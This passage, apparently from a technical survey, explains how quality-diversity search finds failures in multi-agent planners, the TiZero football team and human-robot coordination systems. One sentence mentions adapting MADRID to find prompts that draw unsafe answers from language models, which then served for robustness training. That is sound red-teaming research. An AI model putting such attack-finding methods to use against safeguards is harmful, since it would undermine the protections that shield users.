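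QD-MAPPER's network has three layers, each of which processes areas of 3 by 3 tiles, so a tile's update can depend on others up to three tiles away. The program starts with a fixed, simple seed map and repeatedly feeds the network's output back into it, 50 times in the example that Qian and colleagues show.

The search changes the network's weights, which make up the parameter list θ. The networks in the warehouse study had about 1,500 to 3,000 weights, more than the 1,024 tiles in a 32-by-32 map. Searching over weights still helps because they are continuous numbers, as CMA-MAE requires, and because a change in the rule alters the pattern over the whole map instead of adding a stray obstacle. Unlike the generators for *Mario* and *Zelda* levels, this one needs no human-made maps to learn from, so it isn't tied to their style.

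A solver then repairs each map by changing as few tiles as possible so that all free tiles are connected and the number of obstacles is within the allowed range.

### How QD-MAPPER scores a map

All maps in the main experiments have 32 by 32 tiles, of which 30% to 70% (307 to 717) are obstacles. For each planner, the search evaluates 10,000 maps. It averages each map's results over five instances with evenly spread starts and goals, so it runs the planner 50,000 times. The archive stores maps without starts and goals, because the search does not select those. One search took 6 to 7 hours for PIBT or LTF, 10 hours for PBS and more than 12 hours for CBS or EECBS.

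For CBS, EECBS, PBS and LaCAM3, the objective is the average computing time. A run that finds no solution within 20 seconds counts as 20 seconds. Computing time is easy to measure, but it depends on the computer. A planner that fails on a map within this limit might succeed on a faster machine, or if the operator can wait a minute.

PIBT and LTF choose each step quickly but can deadlock, so that some robots never arrive. For them, the search minimises a regularised success rate (RSR):

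RSR = SR if SR < 1, and RSR = C·SR − SoC if SR = 1

SR is the share of robots that reach their goals within the step limit, SoC is the sum of all travel times, and C is a large constant. Without the second case, every map on which all robots arrive would have the same score, and the search could not favor maps that force long detours and may be close to causing a deadlock.

Averaging this score over five instances can give a map that strands many robots a higher score than one that strands few. Suppose C = 100,000 and there are 150 robots. On map X, all robots arrive in one instance, with a total travel time of 6,000 steps, but 90% get stuck in each of the other four. On map Y, exactly one robot gets stuck in every instance. The average is about 18,800 for X and 0.993 for Y, so the search treats Y as the worse map. In effect, the average ranks maps first by the number of instances in which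 every robot arrives. This suits an operator who needs every robot to arrive, but not one who mainly cares how many get stuck.

### Obstacle count and tile patterns

The archive's first measure is the number of obstacles. The second is how far the map's local patterns differ from those of human-made mazes. A window of 3 by 3 tiles can contain 2⁹ = 512 different patterns of obstacles and free tiles, and a 32-by-32 map has 900 such windows. The program counts how often each pattern occurs and compares the resulting distribution p with the distribution q in a set of maze maps. For this it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, usually written as

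D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the two distributions are identical, D is 0. Suppose there were only two patterns, and each made up half of the windows in the mazes, but in the new map one made up 90% and the other 10%. Then D would be 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

This measure distinguishes styles of map well but captures little about routes. A single tile belongs to at most nine of the 900 windows, so blocking it would barely change D. But if that tile is the only opening on the much shorter of two routes between the halves of a map, blocking it would send many robots on a detour.

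Qian and colleagues chose the two measures by comparing them with alternatives. On about 4,370 generated maps, the number of obstacles predicted PBS's computing time better than a measure of how unevenly shortest paths use the free tiles. Using the entropy of the tile patterns, which measures their irregularity, led to less varied maps. A more complex comparison of map graphs gave a similar spread to the KL divergence but took more computation. All these comparisons used PBS, so there is little evidence that the same two measures would be best for LaCAM3 or LTF.

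### Where the planners fail

Many of the hard maps contain long corridors, often with openings only one tile wide between them, or pockets (free tiles with obstacles on three sides) like the one in the PBS example. The easy maps tend to have large open areas, short obstacles or corridors at least two tiles wide.

To check the results, Qian and colleagues picked four sample maps per planner and ran 200 instances on each. The last two columns show each planner's lowest and highest success rates across its four maps.

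| Planner | Robots | Limit per run | Hardest sample map | Easiest sample map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 50 | 20 seconds | 0% | 78% |
| EECBS | 50 | 20 seconds | 0% | 100% |
| PBS | 50 | 20 seconds | 0% | 88% |
| LaCAM3 | 100 | 20 seconds | 5% | 98% |
| PIBT | 150 | 1,000 steps | 12% | 96% |
| LTF | 150 | 512 steps | 8% | 98% |

The rows do not rank the planners, because each has its own maps and the team sizes differ.

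LaCAM3 is the most surprising case. Qian and colleagues cite an earlier claim that it solves 99% of the standard benchmark. On three of their sample maps, it ran out of time during the search and solved only 5%, 11% and 18% of the instances in the longer test. These results can both be true because the 99% is an average over a fixed benchmark, while the three maps came from a search that selected for difficulty. Someone who knew only the benchmark figure might install LaCAM3 in a building full of narrow aisles without expecting such failures.

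The study does not show whether a QD search was needed to find these maps. The standard benchmark already includes mazes, although Qian and colleagues say that long corridors with narrow entries are underrepresented in it. Hand-written generators can also be designed to produce corridors. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), for example, describes a maze generator that favours long corridors by usually extending a wall straight ahead. Qian and colleagues did not run LaCAM3 on a few thousand maps from a generator like this, or on random maps. Their results are therefore good evidence that LaCAM3 has this weakness, but not that QD search finds it faster than simpler methods.

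On one map with many pockets, PBS usually ran out of time and solved 17% of the instances. On another, with long corridors and one-tile openings, it reported no solution for all 200 instances. Priority planning can miss solutions by design, as the five-tile corridor shows, but the benchmark maps had not exposed this. On a corridor map with more openings, PBS solved 87% of the instances.

A report of "no solution" could also mean that none exists. The repair step guarantees that the free tiles are connected, but not that the robots can get past one another. Without the pocket, for example, robots A and B could never swap ends. Impossible instances are probably rare here because there are only 50 robots on at least 307 free tiles. Running a second planner on the same instances would identify many of the solvable ones.

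### Maps that separate two planners

QD-MAPPER can also search for maps that are easy for one planner and hard for another. For EECBS and PBS, the objective is the difference in average computing time:

f = |t(EECBS) − t(PBS)|

A map scores close to zero if both planners fail on it or both solve it immediately. A large difference between the planners shows that at least one can solve some of the instances, so the map itself does not explain the other's failure.

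Qian and colleagues again ran 200 instances on four sample maps, with 50 robots.

| Map | EECBS solved | EECBS time | PBS solved | PBS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.5% | 4.3 s | 69.5% | 12.5 s |
| B | 56.5% | 9.8 s | 96.5% | 2.0 s |
| C | 14.5% | 18.3 s | 43.0% | 13.7 s |
| D | 100% | 1.1 s | 77.5% | 7.4 s |

With 200 runs, each percentage has a standard error of at most about 3.5 points, so gaps of 22 to 40 points are too large to be due to chance. EECBS did better on map A, which has long, wide corridors with pockets between them, and on map D, an irregular map with many pockets. PBS did better on map C, whose narrow corridors are open at both ends. Qian and colleagues suggest that the open ends may make conflicts easier for PBS to resolve.

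These four maps are extreme cases. On most maps in the archive, the two planners performed about equally well, and both usually failed on maps with more than 512 obstacles. An earlier comparison that Qian and colleagues cite found EECBS better on five of six benchmark maps. The new results don't contradict that finding, but they show how much such a comparison can depend on the choice of maps.

The comparison of PIBT and LTF had a similar outcome. LTF's developers had reported that it beats PIBT on warehouse maps. In the generated archive, the two were mostly level on maps with less than half their area covered by obstacles, and PIBT was generally 5 to 10 percentage points ahead on denser maps. In the 200-instance tests, PIBT had a success rate of 70% and LTF 56% on a map with many pockets. LTF led on two other maps, 96% to 80% and 80% to 52%, and both reached 96% on an open map.

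The objective measures the size of the gap between the planners but not which one is faster, so each cell keeps only the map with the larger gap. If PBS is nine seconds faster on one map and EECBS is eight seconds faster on another in the same cell, the archive discards the second map. Maps of this kind then appear to favour PBS, even though each planner is much faster on some of them. Running two searches, one for each direction, would keep both maps but double the computation.

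The method is most useful to someone choosing between two planners for an existing building. They could look up the cells whose obstacle counts and patterns are similar to the building's, and check whether either planner fails badly there. The developer of a new planner could run the search against the old one to see where the new one does worse.

### Maps with a set connectivity

In *Map Connectivity and Empirical Hardness of Grid-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problem*, Ren, Ewing and colleagues (2024) also generated maps with MAP-Elites, but they ran no planner during the search. They aimed for a chosen value of λ₂, a measure of how well connected a map is.

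To compute it, they treat the map as a graph, with free tiles as nodes and a link between each pair of neighbours. A is the matrix that records which tiles are neighbours, and D is a diagonal matrix with each tile's number of neighbours. The normalised Laplacian matrix is

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and λ₂ is its second-smallest eigenvalue. It is close to zero when a map has large areas with only thin connections between them. Cheeger's inequality makes this precise:

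λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ₂)

The conductance φ is the smallest possible ratio between the number of links crossed by a cut that divides the map in two and the number of links on the smaller side.

Poor connections between areas of a map cause conflicts because many robots need the same few tiles. If 40 robots have random starts and goals in two equal rooms, about 20 will need to change rooms. With one door, all of them have to pass through it, while with two equally convenient doors, only about ten use each.

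The objective was to come as close as possible to the desired λ₂. The measures were the share of obstacles and how densely they clustered. To create a new map, the program added or removed up to five obstacles or copied a region from another map. It then reopened as few tiles as necessary to reconnect any separate areas.

Ren and colleagues first tested four optimal planners on 36 maps of 32 by 32 tiles, five of which came from the standard benchmark. Each map had 100 instances, and the time limit was 300 seconds. They then ran one of the planners on 851 maps from the QD generator. In both tests, hard instances were more common on maps with a low λ₂, but many such maps were easy.

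An experiment with a maze shows why λ₂ is an unreliable guide to a map's difficulty. Ren and colleagues widened some of the maze's corridors from one tile to two without changing the number of obstacles. The maze became much easier for the planner, but λ₂ rose only from 0.000101 to 0.000154. Two-tile corridors let robots pass each other, which helps the planner but hardly changes how well the map is connected.

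Qian and colleagues measure difficulty directly, which takes 50,000 planner runs per search, and their hard maps are hard for one particular planner. Maps with a chosen λ₂ take much less computation to produce. They are also better suited to a shared benchmark because they aren't selected for any planner's weaknesses, but this makes them less useful for finding failures. Qian and colleagues also combined the two approaches in one search for PBS, using λ₂ and the number of obstacles as measures, and most of the maps it found were hard.

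### Larger teams, larger maps and real vehicles

The number of robots is fixed during each search, which makes the obstacle axis hard to interpret. The share of free tiles taken up by 150 robots rises from 21% with 307 obstacles to 49% with 717. PIBT's success rate falls as the number of obstacles rises, but some of this fall must be due to crowding, which would also occur in an open hall with too many robots. Ren and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the ratio of robots to free tiles constant in their comparisons. A QD archive could use that ratio as a third measure.

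A 32-by-32 grid is also small. The benchmark has maps of up to 256 by 256 tiles, and the second warehouse study cites a report that Amazon's fulfilment centres have more than 4,000 robots. Qian and colleagues repeated the search on 64-by-64 maps for PBS and PIBT and found a similar distribution of easy and hard maps. Searching much larger maps would take a lot of computing time. In the warehouse study, a single repair at 101 by 102 tiles could take eight hours. A generator that learned on small maps could draw large ones with the same pattern, but the planner would still have to be tested on them, since a corridor four times as long may cause different delays.

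On these grids, every robot moves exactly one tile per time step. Real vehicles take time to turn and accelerate, and one that runs late can hold up others that planned to pass behind it. They also receive new goals while driving. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026) describes LSMART, a testbed that runs planners within a fleet management system. LSMART looks several actions ahead for each vehicle and uses the resulting positions as the starts of the next planning problem. A tester could rerun the worst maps from a QD archive in such a system, which would take far less computation than using it for all 50,000 runs. Some grid failures might not matter there, for example if the vehicles have enough to do while a slow planner finishes. A search on the grid alone would still miss any failures that only delays can cause.

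The search also chooses the robots' starts and goals at random. Five instances give a rough average for a map, but robots in a real warehouse may start every shift lined up at the chargers on one side. That arrangement could cause a jam on a map that looks harmless on average. Qian and colleagues suggest varying the team size, map size, starts and goals in future work. Ren and colleagues (2025) consider it an open problem to generate hard instances without assuming how the robots are distributed.

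## Starting positions and opponents for teams trained by reinforcement learning

QD-MAPPER searches over maps and picks the robots' starting positions at random, whereas MADRID keeps the playing field fixed and searches over the starting positions of every player and the ball. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* and tested it on TiZero, a team of simulated footballers.

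TiZero learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to rewards. This training produces a policy, which in TiZero is a neural network that turns what a player observes into its next action.

### What self-play leaves out

*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained a team in Google Research Football, a simulator of the 11-a-side game. All ten outfield players use the same network, while a simple built-in program controls the goalkeeper. Training took 45 days and had two stages. In the first, the players worked through ten levels of difficulty, beginning close to the opponents' goal against slow opponents. Later levels started the players further back and made the opponents stronger.

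The second stage was self-play, in which a team trains against copies of itself. At first, 80% of the matches were against the latest saved copy and 20% against older ones. Once the team won often enough, its opponents were drawn from the whole pool of copies, each with a probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the team's chance of beating that copy. If the pool held three copies that the team beat 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, they would get about 3%, 13% and 83% of the matches.

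This schedule concentrates on difficult opponents, but they all come from the same line of training. If no copy ever walks slowly with the ball, the team never practices tackling a player who does. Samvelyan and colleagues call this overfitting to opponents.

A team can also overfit to its usual situations. Players who share a network can coordinate closely, for example by passing to where a teammate always runs, and that coordination may fail when play starts from an unfamiliar formation. Lin and colleagues added some variety by making all players act at random for a while at the start of training matches, but the researchers still chose the starting formations.

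TiZero won 85% of its matches against other football programs and lost 6.5%. These figures are averages over whole matches from ordinary kick-offs, so they are weak evidence of how well it plays from rare positions.

### A football position as a scenario

A MADRID scenario θ contains the two coordinates of each of 20 outfield players and of the ball, 42 numbers in all. The archive's first two measures are the ball's coordinates, along which it divides the field into 160 regions. Its third axis holds 51 reference policies used to judge TiZero's play. Of these, 48 are checkpoints (copies of TiZero saved during training) and three are the simulator's built-in easy, medium and hard programs. The archive therefore has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

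The search starts with random positions and uses CMA-ME to move the players and the ball. Each new scenario keeps the reference policy of the stored scenario it came from. As in *QED*, a full archive means little because the program sets the measures itself, so the objective matters more.

Each run lasts at most 128 time steps and ends early if either side scores. A full match has 3,000 steps in five minutes, so a run covers about 13 seconds of play. The simulator is partly random, so the same shot may go in once and miss the next time. To account for this, the researchers repeated every test four times and averaged the results. They also ran the search with three random seeds. One search of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor and ten processor cores.

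### Regret and its lower bound

Regret is a better objective than goals conceded because it compares TiZero with the best possible policy in the same position. A search that maximized goals conceded could place an opponent with the ball in front of an open goal, where TiZero would concede however well it played.

Call the two sides yellow and blue, and let V(A, B) be the average result for yellow when policy A controls yellow and policy B controls blue. The result is 1 if yellow scores, −1 if blue scores and 0 if nobody does. With T for TiZero and π* for the best policy against it in that scenario,

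Regret = V(π*, T) − V(T, T)

Nobody knows π*, so MADRID puts a reference policy R in its place:

Estimate = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

By definition, no policy does better against TiZero in this scenario than π*. Therefore V(R, T) ≤ V(π*, T), and subtracting V(T, T) from both sides gives

Estimate ≤ Regret

Suppose the best possible policy would score for yellow in 80% of runs, the easy built-in program scores in 50% and TiZero in 10%, and blue never scores. The estimate is 0.4, while the true regret is 0.7. Yellow could have done better here, because the easy program did, even though that program would lose most full matches to TiZero. If the only reference scored in 5% of runs, the estimate would be −0.05 and the search would miss the weakness, so a low estimate is not evidence that TiZero played well.

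A weak player can expose a strong player's flaws. In an extreme case that Samvelyan and colleagues cite, an adversarial program beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games, although human amateurs easily beat the adversary.

The estimate for a single pair of runs can take any whole value from −2 to 2. These are some of the combinations, all from yellow's point of view:

| Reference plays yellow | TiZero plays yellow | Estimate |
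|---|---|---|
| scores | no goal | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| scores | concedes | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| no goal | concedes | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| concedes | concedes | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| concedes | scores | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The fourth row covers the open-goal position, which is of no use to the search unless some reference policy can prevent the goal. One stored scenario had an estimate of 1.75. With four runs for each policy, this means that seven of the eight runs had the worst possible result for TiZero, and the eighth ended without a goal.

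The lower bound holds for true averages but can fail for averages of four runs. Suppose yellow scores half the time and blue never scores, whichever policy plays yellow, so the regret estimate should be zero. There is still a 1 in 2⁸ = 256 chance that the reference scores in all four of its runs and TiZero in none, which gives an estimate of 1. Among 5,000 such scenarios, about 20 would get this estimate by chance, and the archive would tend to keep them because it stores the highest values.

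Repeating the runs for the stored scenarios would correct this. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) use a similar check for navigation policies in *No Regrets*. They run a policy ten times on each of 10,000 random but solvable maps, then run it again on the maps with the worst results before reporting a success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues don't describe a second round of runs.

### How often weaker policies did better

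In about 90% of the scenarios MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other runs ended without a goal. A reference policy can do better without scoring if it prevents a goal that TiZero concedes, as the third row of the table shows.

The search selected these scenarios because TiZero did badly in them, so the percentages don't mean that TiZero plays worse than its old checkpoints from 90% of all positions. On random positions, the average estimate was slightly below zero, so TiZero was still the better team overall.

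The random positions were one of two baselines. The other kept an archive like MADRID's but filled it only with new random positions instead of altering stored ones. It did almost as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind. This is good evidence that altering earlier failures helps, at least when the goal is a high estimate. The researchers did not count how many different weaknesses each method exposed.

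Later checkpoints tended to produce higher estimates than early ones, and the built-in programs produced estimates about as high as those from checkpoints in the middle of training. High estimates occurred all over the field but were more common when the ball was near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. The short runs may partly explain this pattern. A team that starts at its own end has 13 seconds to score, so the run often ends before a mistake there can affect the result.

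### Own goals, offside passes and slow opponents

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the scenarios with the highest estimates and described eleven kinds of failure. Some of them are:

| TiZero | Reference policy from the same position |
|---|---|
| shoots into its own goal | counterattacks and often scores |
| passes to a teammate who is clearly offside | runs at the goal and scores |
| shoots from a narrow angle | first moves towards the centre |
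| shoots while sprinting, and the goalkeeper blocks it | stops sprinting before the shot |
| hesitates in front of the goal and loses the ball | shoots at once |
| retreats as a whole team and leaves one attacker alone | moves the attacker to a better position and often scores |

TiZero also had trouble with slow opponents. Its players sprint all the time and try to block an opponent instead of tackling. In one scenario, a player with the ball walked past three of them and scored. This could be overfitting to opponents if TiZero's copies also sprinted all the time, but the researchers did not test that explanation, for instance by training a version against slow players.

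The eleven kinds may have fewer than eleven causes, like the ways Wei's flocking robots split up. Constant sprinting alone could explain both the failed tackles and the blocked shots.

The offside passes are puzzling because TiZero's observations include a marker for teammates who may be offside. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. But Lin and colleagues show its defenders moving up in a line to catch an opponent offside, and a forward timing a run to stay onside. TiZero may handle the rule well only in familiar formations.

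### Whether the positions could arise in a match

The starting positions probably make offside passes more common than in a match. An attacker is offside when nearer the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. The last opponent is usually the goalkeeper, so in practice the attacker has to be ahead of the ball and every outfield defender. MADRID places ten attackers, ten defenders and the ball at random over the same stretch of field. Each of these 21 is equally likely to be furthest forward, so the chance that at least one attacker starts offside is 10/21, or nearly half. A team in a real match would normally try to avoid this.

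The search doesn't check whether normal play could lead to a position. The 42 numbers also leave out the players' speeds and the match history. TiZero's network has a memory of earlier observations, which would normally contain the previous few seconds of play. In these tests it starts in the middle of an attack without that history, which may cause some of its mistakes.

A tester could make the positions more plausible by taking them from recorded matches and letting the search move each player by only a metre or two. Some of those matches would have to be against unfamiliar opponents, since TiZero's matches against itself mostly contain familiar situations. Positions that never arise in matches can still reveal weaknesses that don't depend on where the players start, such as constant sprinting. But an own goal from a bizarre formation may never happen in a match.

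None of this is direct evidence about physical robots. The simulated players receive exact positions and choose from 19 actions such as "pass" or "shoot", and the simulator handles their movement. A football robot has to find the ball with a camera and may slip when it turns. MADRID does show that a QD search can find tactical mistakes in a decentralised team of ten learned players without access to their network's internals. Someone with a robot team could apply it in a physics simulator that can start from any position. Saved checkpoints would provide the reference policies with little extra effort.

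### Opponents as part of the scenario

The reference policies on MADRID's third axis show what TiZero could have done. TiZero controls blue in both halves of the estimate, while yellow is controlled by the reference policy in one half and by TiZero in the other. The reference policy is therefore an opponent only from blue's point of view. A high estimate can occur because TiZero attacks poorly as yellow or because it can't defend against an unfamiliar style as blue.

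Testing TiZero (T) against another opponent O would require computing V(R, O) − V(T, O), which is how much better the reference (R) does than TiZero when both face O. The opponent would then actually be part of the scenario.

Position and opponent need to be searched together. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, illustrates this with invented regrets for three opponents on four maps:

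| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Choosing the worst map and the worst opponent separately gives map 3 and opponent C, with a regret of 0.4. The worst pair is map 1 and opponent A, with a regret of 0.6.

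A search can also create its own opponents. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm called GAME, which fills an archive of strategies for one side, fixes a varied selection of them, and then searches for strategies for the other side that beat them. The sides swap roles repeatedly. The researchers applied GAME to several games, including a battle between groups of agents. In two other games, it found stronger strategies than a search that fixed one side, but covered less of the space of behaviours.

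The original version of GAME selects opponents by how differently they behave. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, instead hold a tournament and group opponents by how well they do against each strategy. This raised quality and diversity on Pong, on a cat-and-mouse game and on a game of pursuers and evaders. GAME does not test a fixed team, but a tester could use the same kind of tournament to choose opponents, because a second opponent that troubles exactly the same teams as the first adds little to the test.

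### Estimating regret without reference policies

Many training methods estimate regret from the policy's own records. One common estimate is the best result the policy has ever had on a map minus the result it predicts. This takes little computation, but it fails if the predictions are bad.

Rutherford and colleagues checked two such estimates on 2,500 maps in the single-robot version of JaxNav, a simulator of wheeled robots that sense obstacles with a laser scanner. The estimate just described was slightly higher on maps that the robot solved more often, when it should have been lower. In the multi-robot version, training methods that relied on these estimates did no better than training on random maps. True regret worked well in the simple settings where the researchers could compute it.

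To improve the regret estimate, *TRACED* (2025) adds the error in a policy's predictions of what will happen next. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also find that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and propose one that identifies them better. MADRID avoids the problem with predictions by playing out both games, but it needs a reference policy that can exploit the weakness.

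### Retraining on the failures

Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero to future work. No later study appears to have retrained it or applied MADRID's search to another learned team.

The nearest evidence comes from MAESTRO, an earlier method that Samvelyan's thesis also covers. It trains a player on pairs of maps and opponents with high estimated regret, drawing the opponents from saved copies of the player. In a two-player laser-tag game and a two-car racing game, its players beat those from methods that chose maps and opponents separately. They also beat specialists trained only on the test map, which MAESTRO's players had never seen. But each side had a single player, so the results don't measure coordination within a team. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) extends the approach to cooperative partners. For that setting, *ROTATE* (2025) warns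 that maximising regret alone can produce incompetent partners.

Samvelyan's thesis adapts MADRID's approach to find prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. Models trained further on these prompts were more resistant to new attacks, including those found by a fresh search. This is encouraging, but a football team might respond differently, because a change in how one player behaves can disrupt its coordination with the other nine.

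Scenarios that a policy sometimes solves may be better training material than the worst failures in an archive. Rutherford and colleagues favour maps with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. The value is 0.25 for a map that the policy solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10% of the time and zero for one it never solves. Training on maps chosen this way beat the regret-based methods in all four test settings, including JaxNav with several robots. For TiZero, scenarios with a moderate success rate might therefore be more useful at first than the one with an estimate of 1.75.

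A retrained team would also need a new search, as Wei's repaired foraging swarm did. The old TiZero could then serve as another reference policy. Any position in which the old version did better than the new one would suggest that the team had lost something in retraining.

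## Human and simulated partners as part of the scenario

A partner, unlike TiZero's opponents, wants the robots to succeed but can still ruin the task, for instance by reaching for the package that a robot has just chosen. Testing for this requires a simulated partner with settings that the search can change.

### Turning a person into numbers

Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe a joystick user with five numbers in their robot-arm study. Their program draws a straight line from the robot's hand to the bottle the user wants and puts five evenly spaced waypoints on it. Each number shifts one waypoint sideways by up to 5 cm. The simulated user steers towards the next waypoint and pushes the joystick harder the further away that waypoint is, because people in pilot tests pushed hard to correct the arm and then eased off. Each of the two bottles adds two coordinates, so a scenario has nine parameters.

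One measure is the noise in the user's input, which is the square root of the summed squares of the five shifts. It runs from 0 for a perfectly straight line to about 11 cm. Another is rationality, which comes from a common model of imperfect choice. The model gives a movement u the probability

P(u) ∝ exp(−β·c), with c = ‖u‖ + ‖x + u − g‖

where x is the position of the hand and g that of the bottle. The cost c is the length of the movement plus the distance that remains afterwards, and β is the user's rationality.

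Suppose the hand is 10 cm from the bottle and the user can move it by 1 cm: towards the bottle, away from it, or to either side. The costs are 10 cm, 12 cm and about 11.05 cm respectively. If β is 0 per centimetre, the user picks each of the four directions 25% of the time. The user moves towards the bottle 54% of the time at β = 1 and about 99% of the time at β = 5.

In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's method, the search shifts the waypoints, and the program then computes the β that best explains the resulting movements. A single badly placed waypoint often produces a low β, which is one reason random sampling found so few rational users. Other researchers let the search choose β directly or assemble a partner's complete policy from a list of rules.

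### The arm that stopped at the wrong bottle

The experiments tested two published algorithms for shared autonomy, in which a robot helps a person steer it. The first, hindsight optimisation, uses the joystick input to update the probability that each bottle is the user's goal. It then chooses the robot's movement as if it were about to learn the true goal.

Most failures were unsurprising. If the bottles stood close together or the user steered erratically, the arm went to the wrong one. But the archive also contained time-outs for users who steered almost perfectly. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed one of these, they saw two bottles in a column in front of the robot, with the user aiming for the one at the back:

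1. The arm set off in the right direction, which took it close to the front bottle.
2. The algorithm's cost function is constant far from a bottle and drops to a lower, linear cost nearby. The front bottle now looked much cheaper than the back one, so nearly all the probability shifted to it.
3. The arm's final movement is the sum of its own command and the user's. Its own command now pointed back to the front bottle.
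4. The simulated user pushes gently when the next waypoint is near. The two commands cancelled out, and the arm stayed where it was until time ran out.

Without the linear part of the cost function, the arm reached the right bottle, both in this case and in a failure with a noisy user. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest that the distance at which the cost starts to fall should depend on how far apart the objects are. Nikolaidis reports that the group used these failures to redesign the cost function.

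Step 4 depends on the simulated user, who pushes the joystick gently. The researchers confirmed in simulation that pushing it as far as it goes frees the arm. A real user could do this, but would have to work against the robot. The wrong guess in step 2 is a real fault, but the arm stops completely partly because the simulated user's push is gentle.

None of the measures described how the bottles lined up, so the archive had no row for this failure, and someone had to replay the stored scenarios to notice it. The researchers propose adding alignment as a measure and searching again, which seems a sensible routine after any first choice of measures.

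The second algorithm, linear policy blending, averages the robot's and user's commands, here with weights of 60% and 40%. The test used a table with one bottle and one obstacle. In a hypothetical case, the robot steers 10 cm to the left of the obstacle's centre and the user steers 10 cm to the right. Each path is safe, but the weighted average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 cm left of the centre, which leads into the obstacle. The search found collisions of this kind even with a nearly perfect user, as earlier theoretical work had predicted. Hindsight optimisation avoided them.

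### Kitchens that decide who does the work

A layout can change how two partners divide a task even if neither partner's program changes. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. A robot and a person have 100 time steps to deliver two soups. For each soup, they must carry three onions to a pot one at a time, wait ten steps, plate the soup and take it to the counter. A GAN trained on human-made layouts generated the kitchens, with a repair step and CMA-ME as the search algorithm.

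The robot infers the person's current job from their movements and chooses a compatible job for itself, much as the arm infers the intended bottle. At each moment, the simulated person takes the most urgent job and ignores the robot.

Fontaine and colleagues used two sets of measures. The first compares workloads by subtracting the number of onions, plates and orders that the person handled from the number that the robot handled. The second describes fluency, or how well the two work together, using concurrent motion (the share of time when both are active) and the number of steps they spend stuck. Two agents count as stuck if they keep the same position and orientation for two steps in a row.

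In three of the four experiments, the objective was good team performance, so each cell held the best kitchen the search found for a given division of work. These archives therefore show varied group behaviour, not only failure. In one kitchen, the onions, pot, plates and counter lay along a narrow corridor, and whoever stood inside it cooked everything. In another, the robot started between the onions and the pot and delivered all the onions, while the person served. A third kind gave each partner a nearby pot, so they worked side by side and shared the load evenly.

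Some behaviours did lower performance. Kitchens with long corridors had little concurrent motion because one partner had to wait for the other to come out. Since there were only two orders, a difference of one order meant the team never delivered the second soup.

The fourth experiment looked for failures. Its objective was the performance of a robot that always knows the person's current job minus that of the robot that has to infer it. Searching for poor performance alone would have favoured kitchens where everything is far apart. Like the regret estimate in MADRID, the subtraction removes most of the difficulty caused by the layout.

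It exposed one fault in the rules for the simulated person and one in the robot. In one kitchen, the person picked up an onion just as the robot dropped the third one into the pot. With no pot left to fill, the person walked to the full one and waited there, which blocked the robot for good. A real cook would have moved. In another kitchen, the two were stuck in a corridor, and a built-in rule made both take random steps to get free. The robot took the person's random step backwards to mean that the person wanted to fetch another onion, so it did not make way.

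The search algorithm contributed less here than in other studies. In one pair of runs with 10,000 kitchens each, CMA-ME filled 624 cells and random sampling of the GAN filled 563. The difference was significant over five runs of each, and CMA-ME's extra kitchens included narrow dead ends that random sampling rarely produced.

### What happened with real players

Before inviting human participants, Fontaine and colleagues checked how much the archives depended on the simulated person's exact behavior. They replaced some of its actions with random ones and compared each kitchen's new measures with its original place in the archive. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the order of the kitchens is unchanged. The workload columns come from the archive of hard kitchens.

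| Random actions | Onions | Plates | Orders | Concurrent motion | Time stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The first row is below 1 because of the random steps that free stuck agents. When one action in ten is random, much of the order remains, but a tester could no longer rely on the exact cell.

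Then 27 people aged 20 to 30 played online with the robot. Each cooked in twelve kitchens: three where the simulation predicted an even workload, three where it predicted an uneven one, three where it predicted high fluency and three where it predicted low fluency. The robot ran the same algorithm in every kitchen.

The differences in onions and orders were significantly larger in the "uneven" kitchens, and concurrent motion was significantly higher in the "high fluency" ones. The difference in plates was not significant. Time spent stuck did not differ significantly either, because people quickly gave way.

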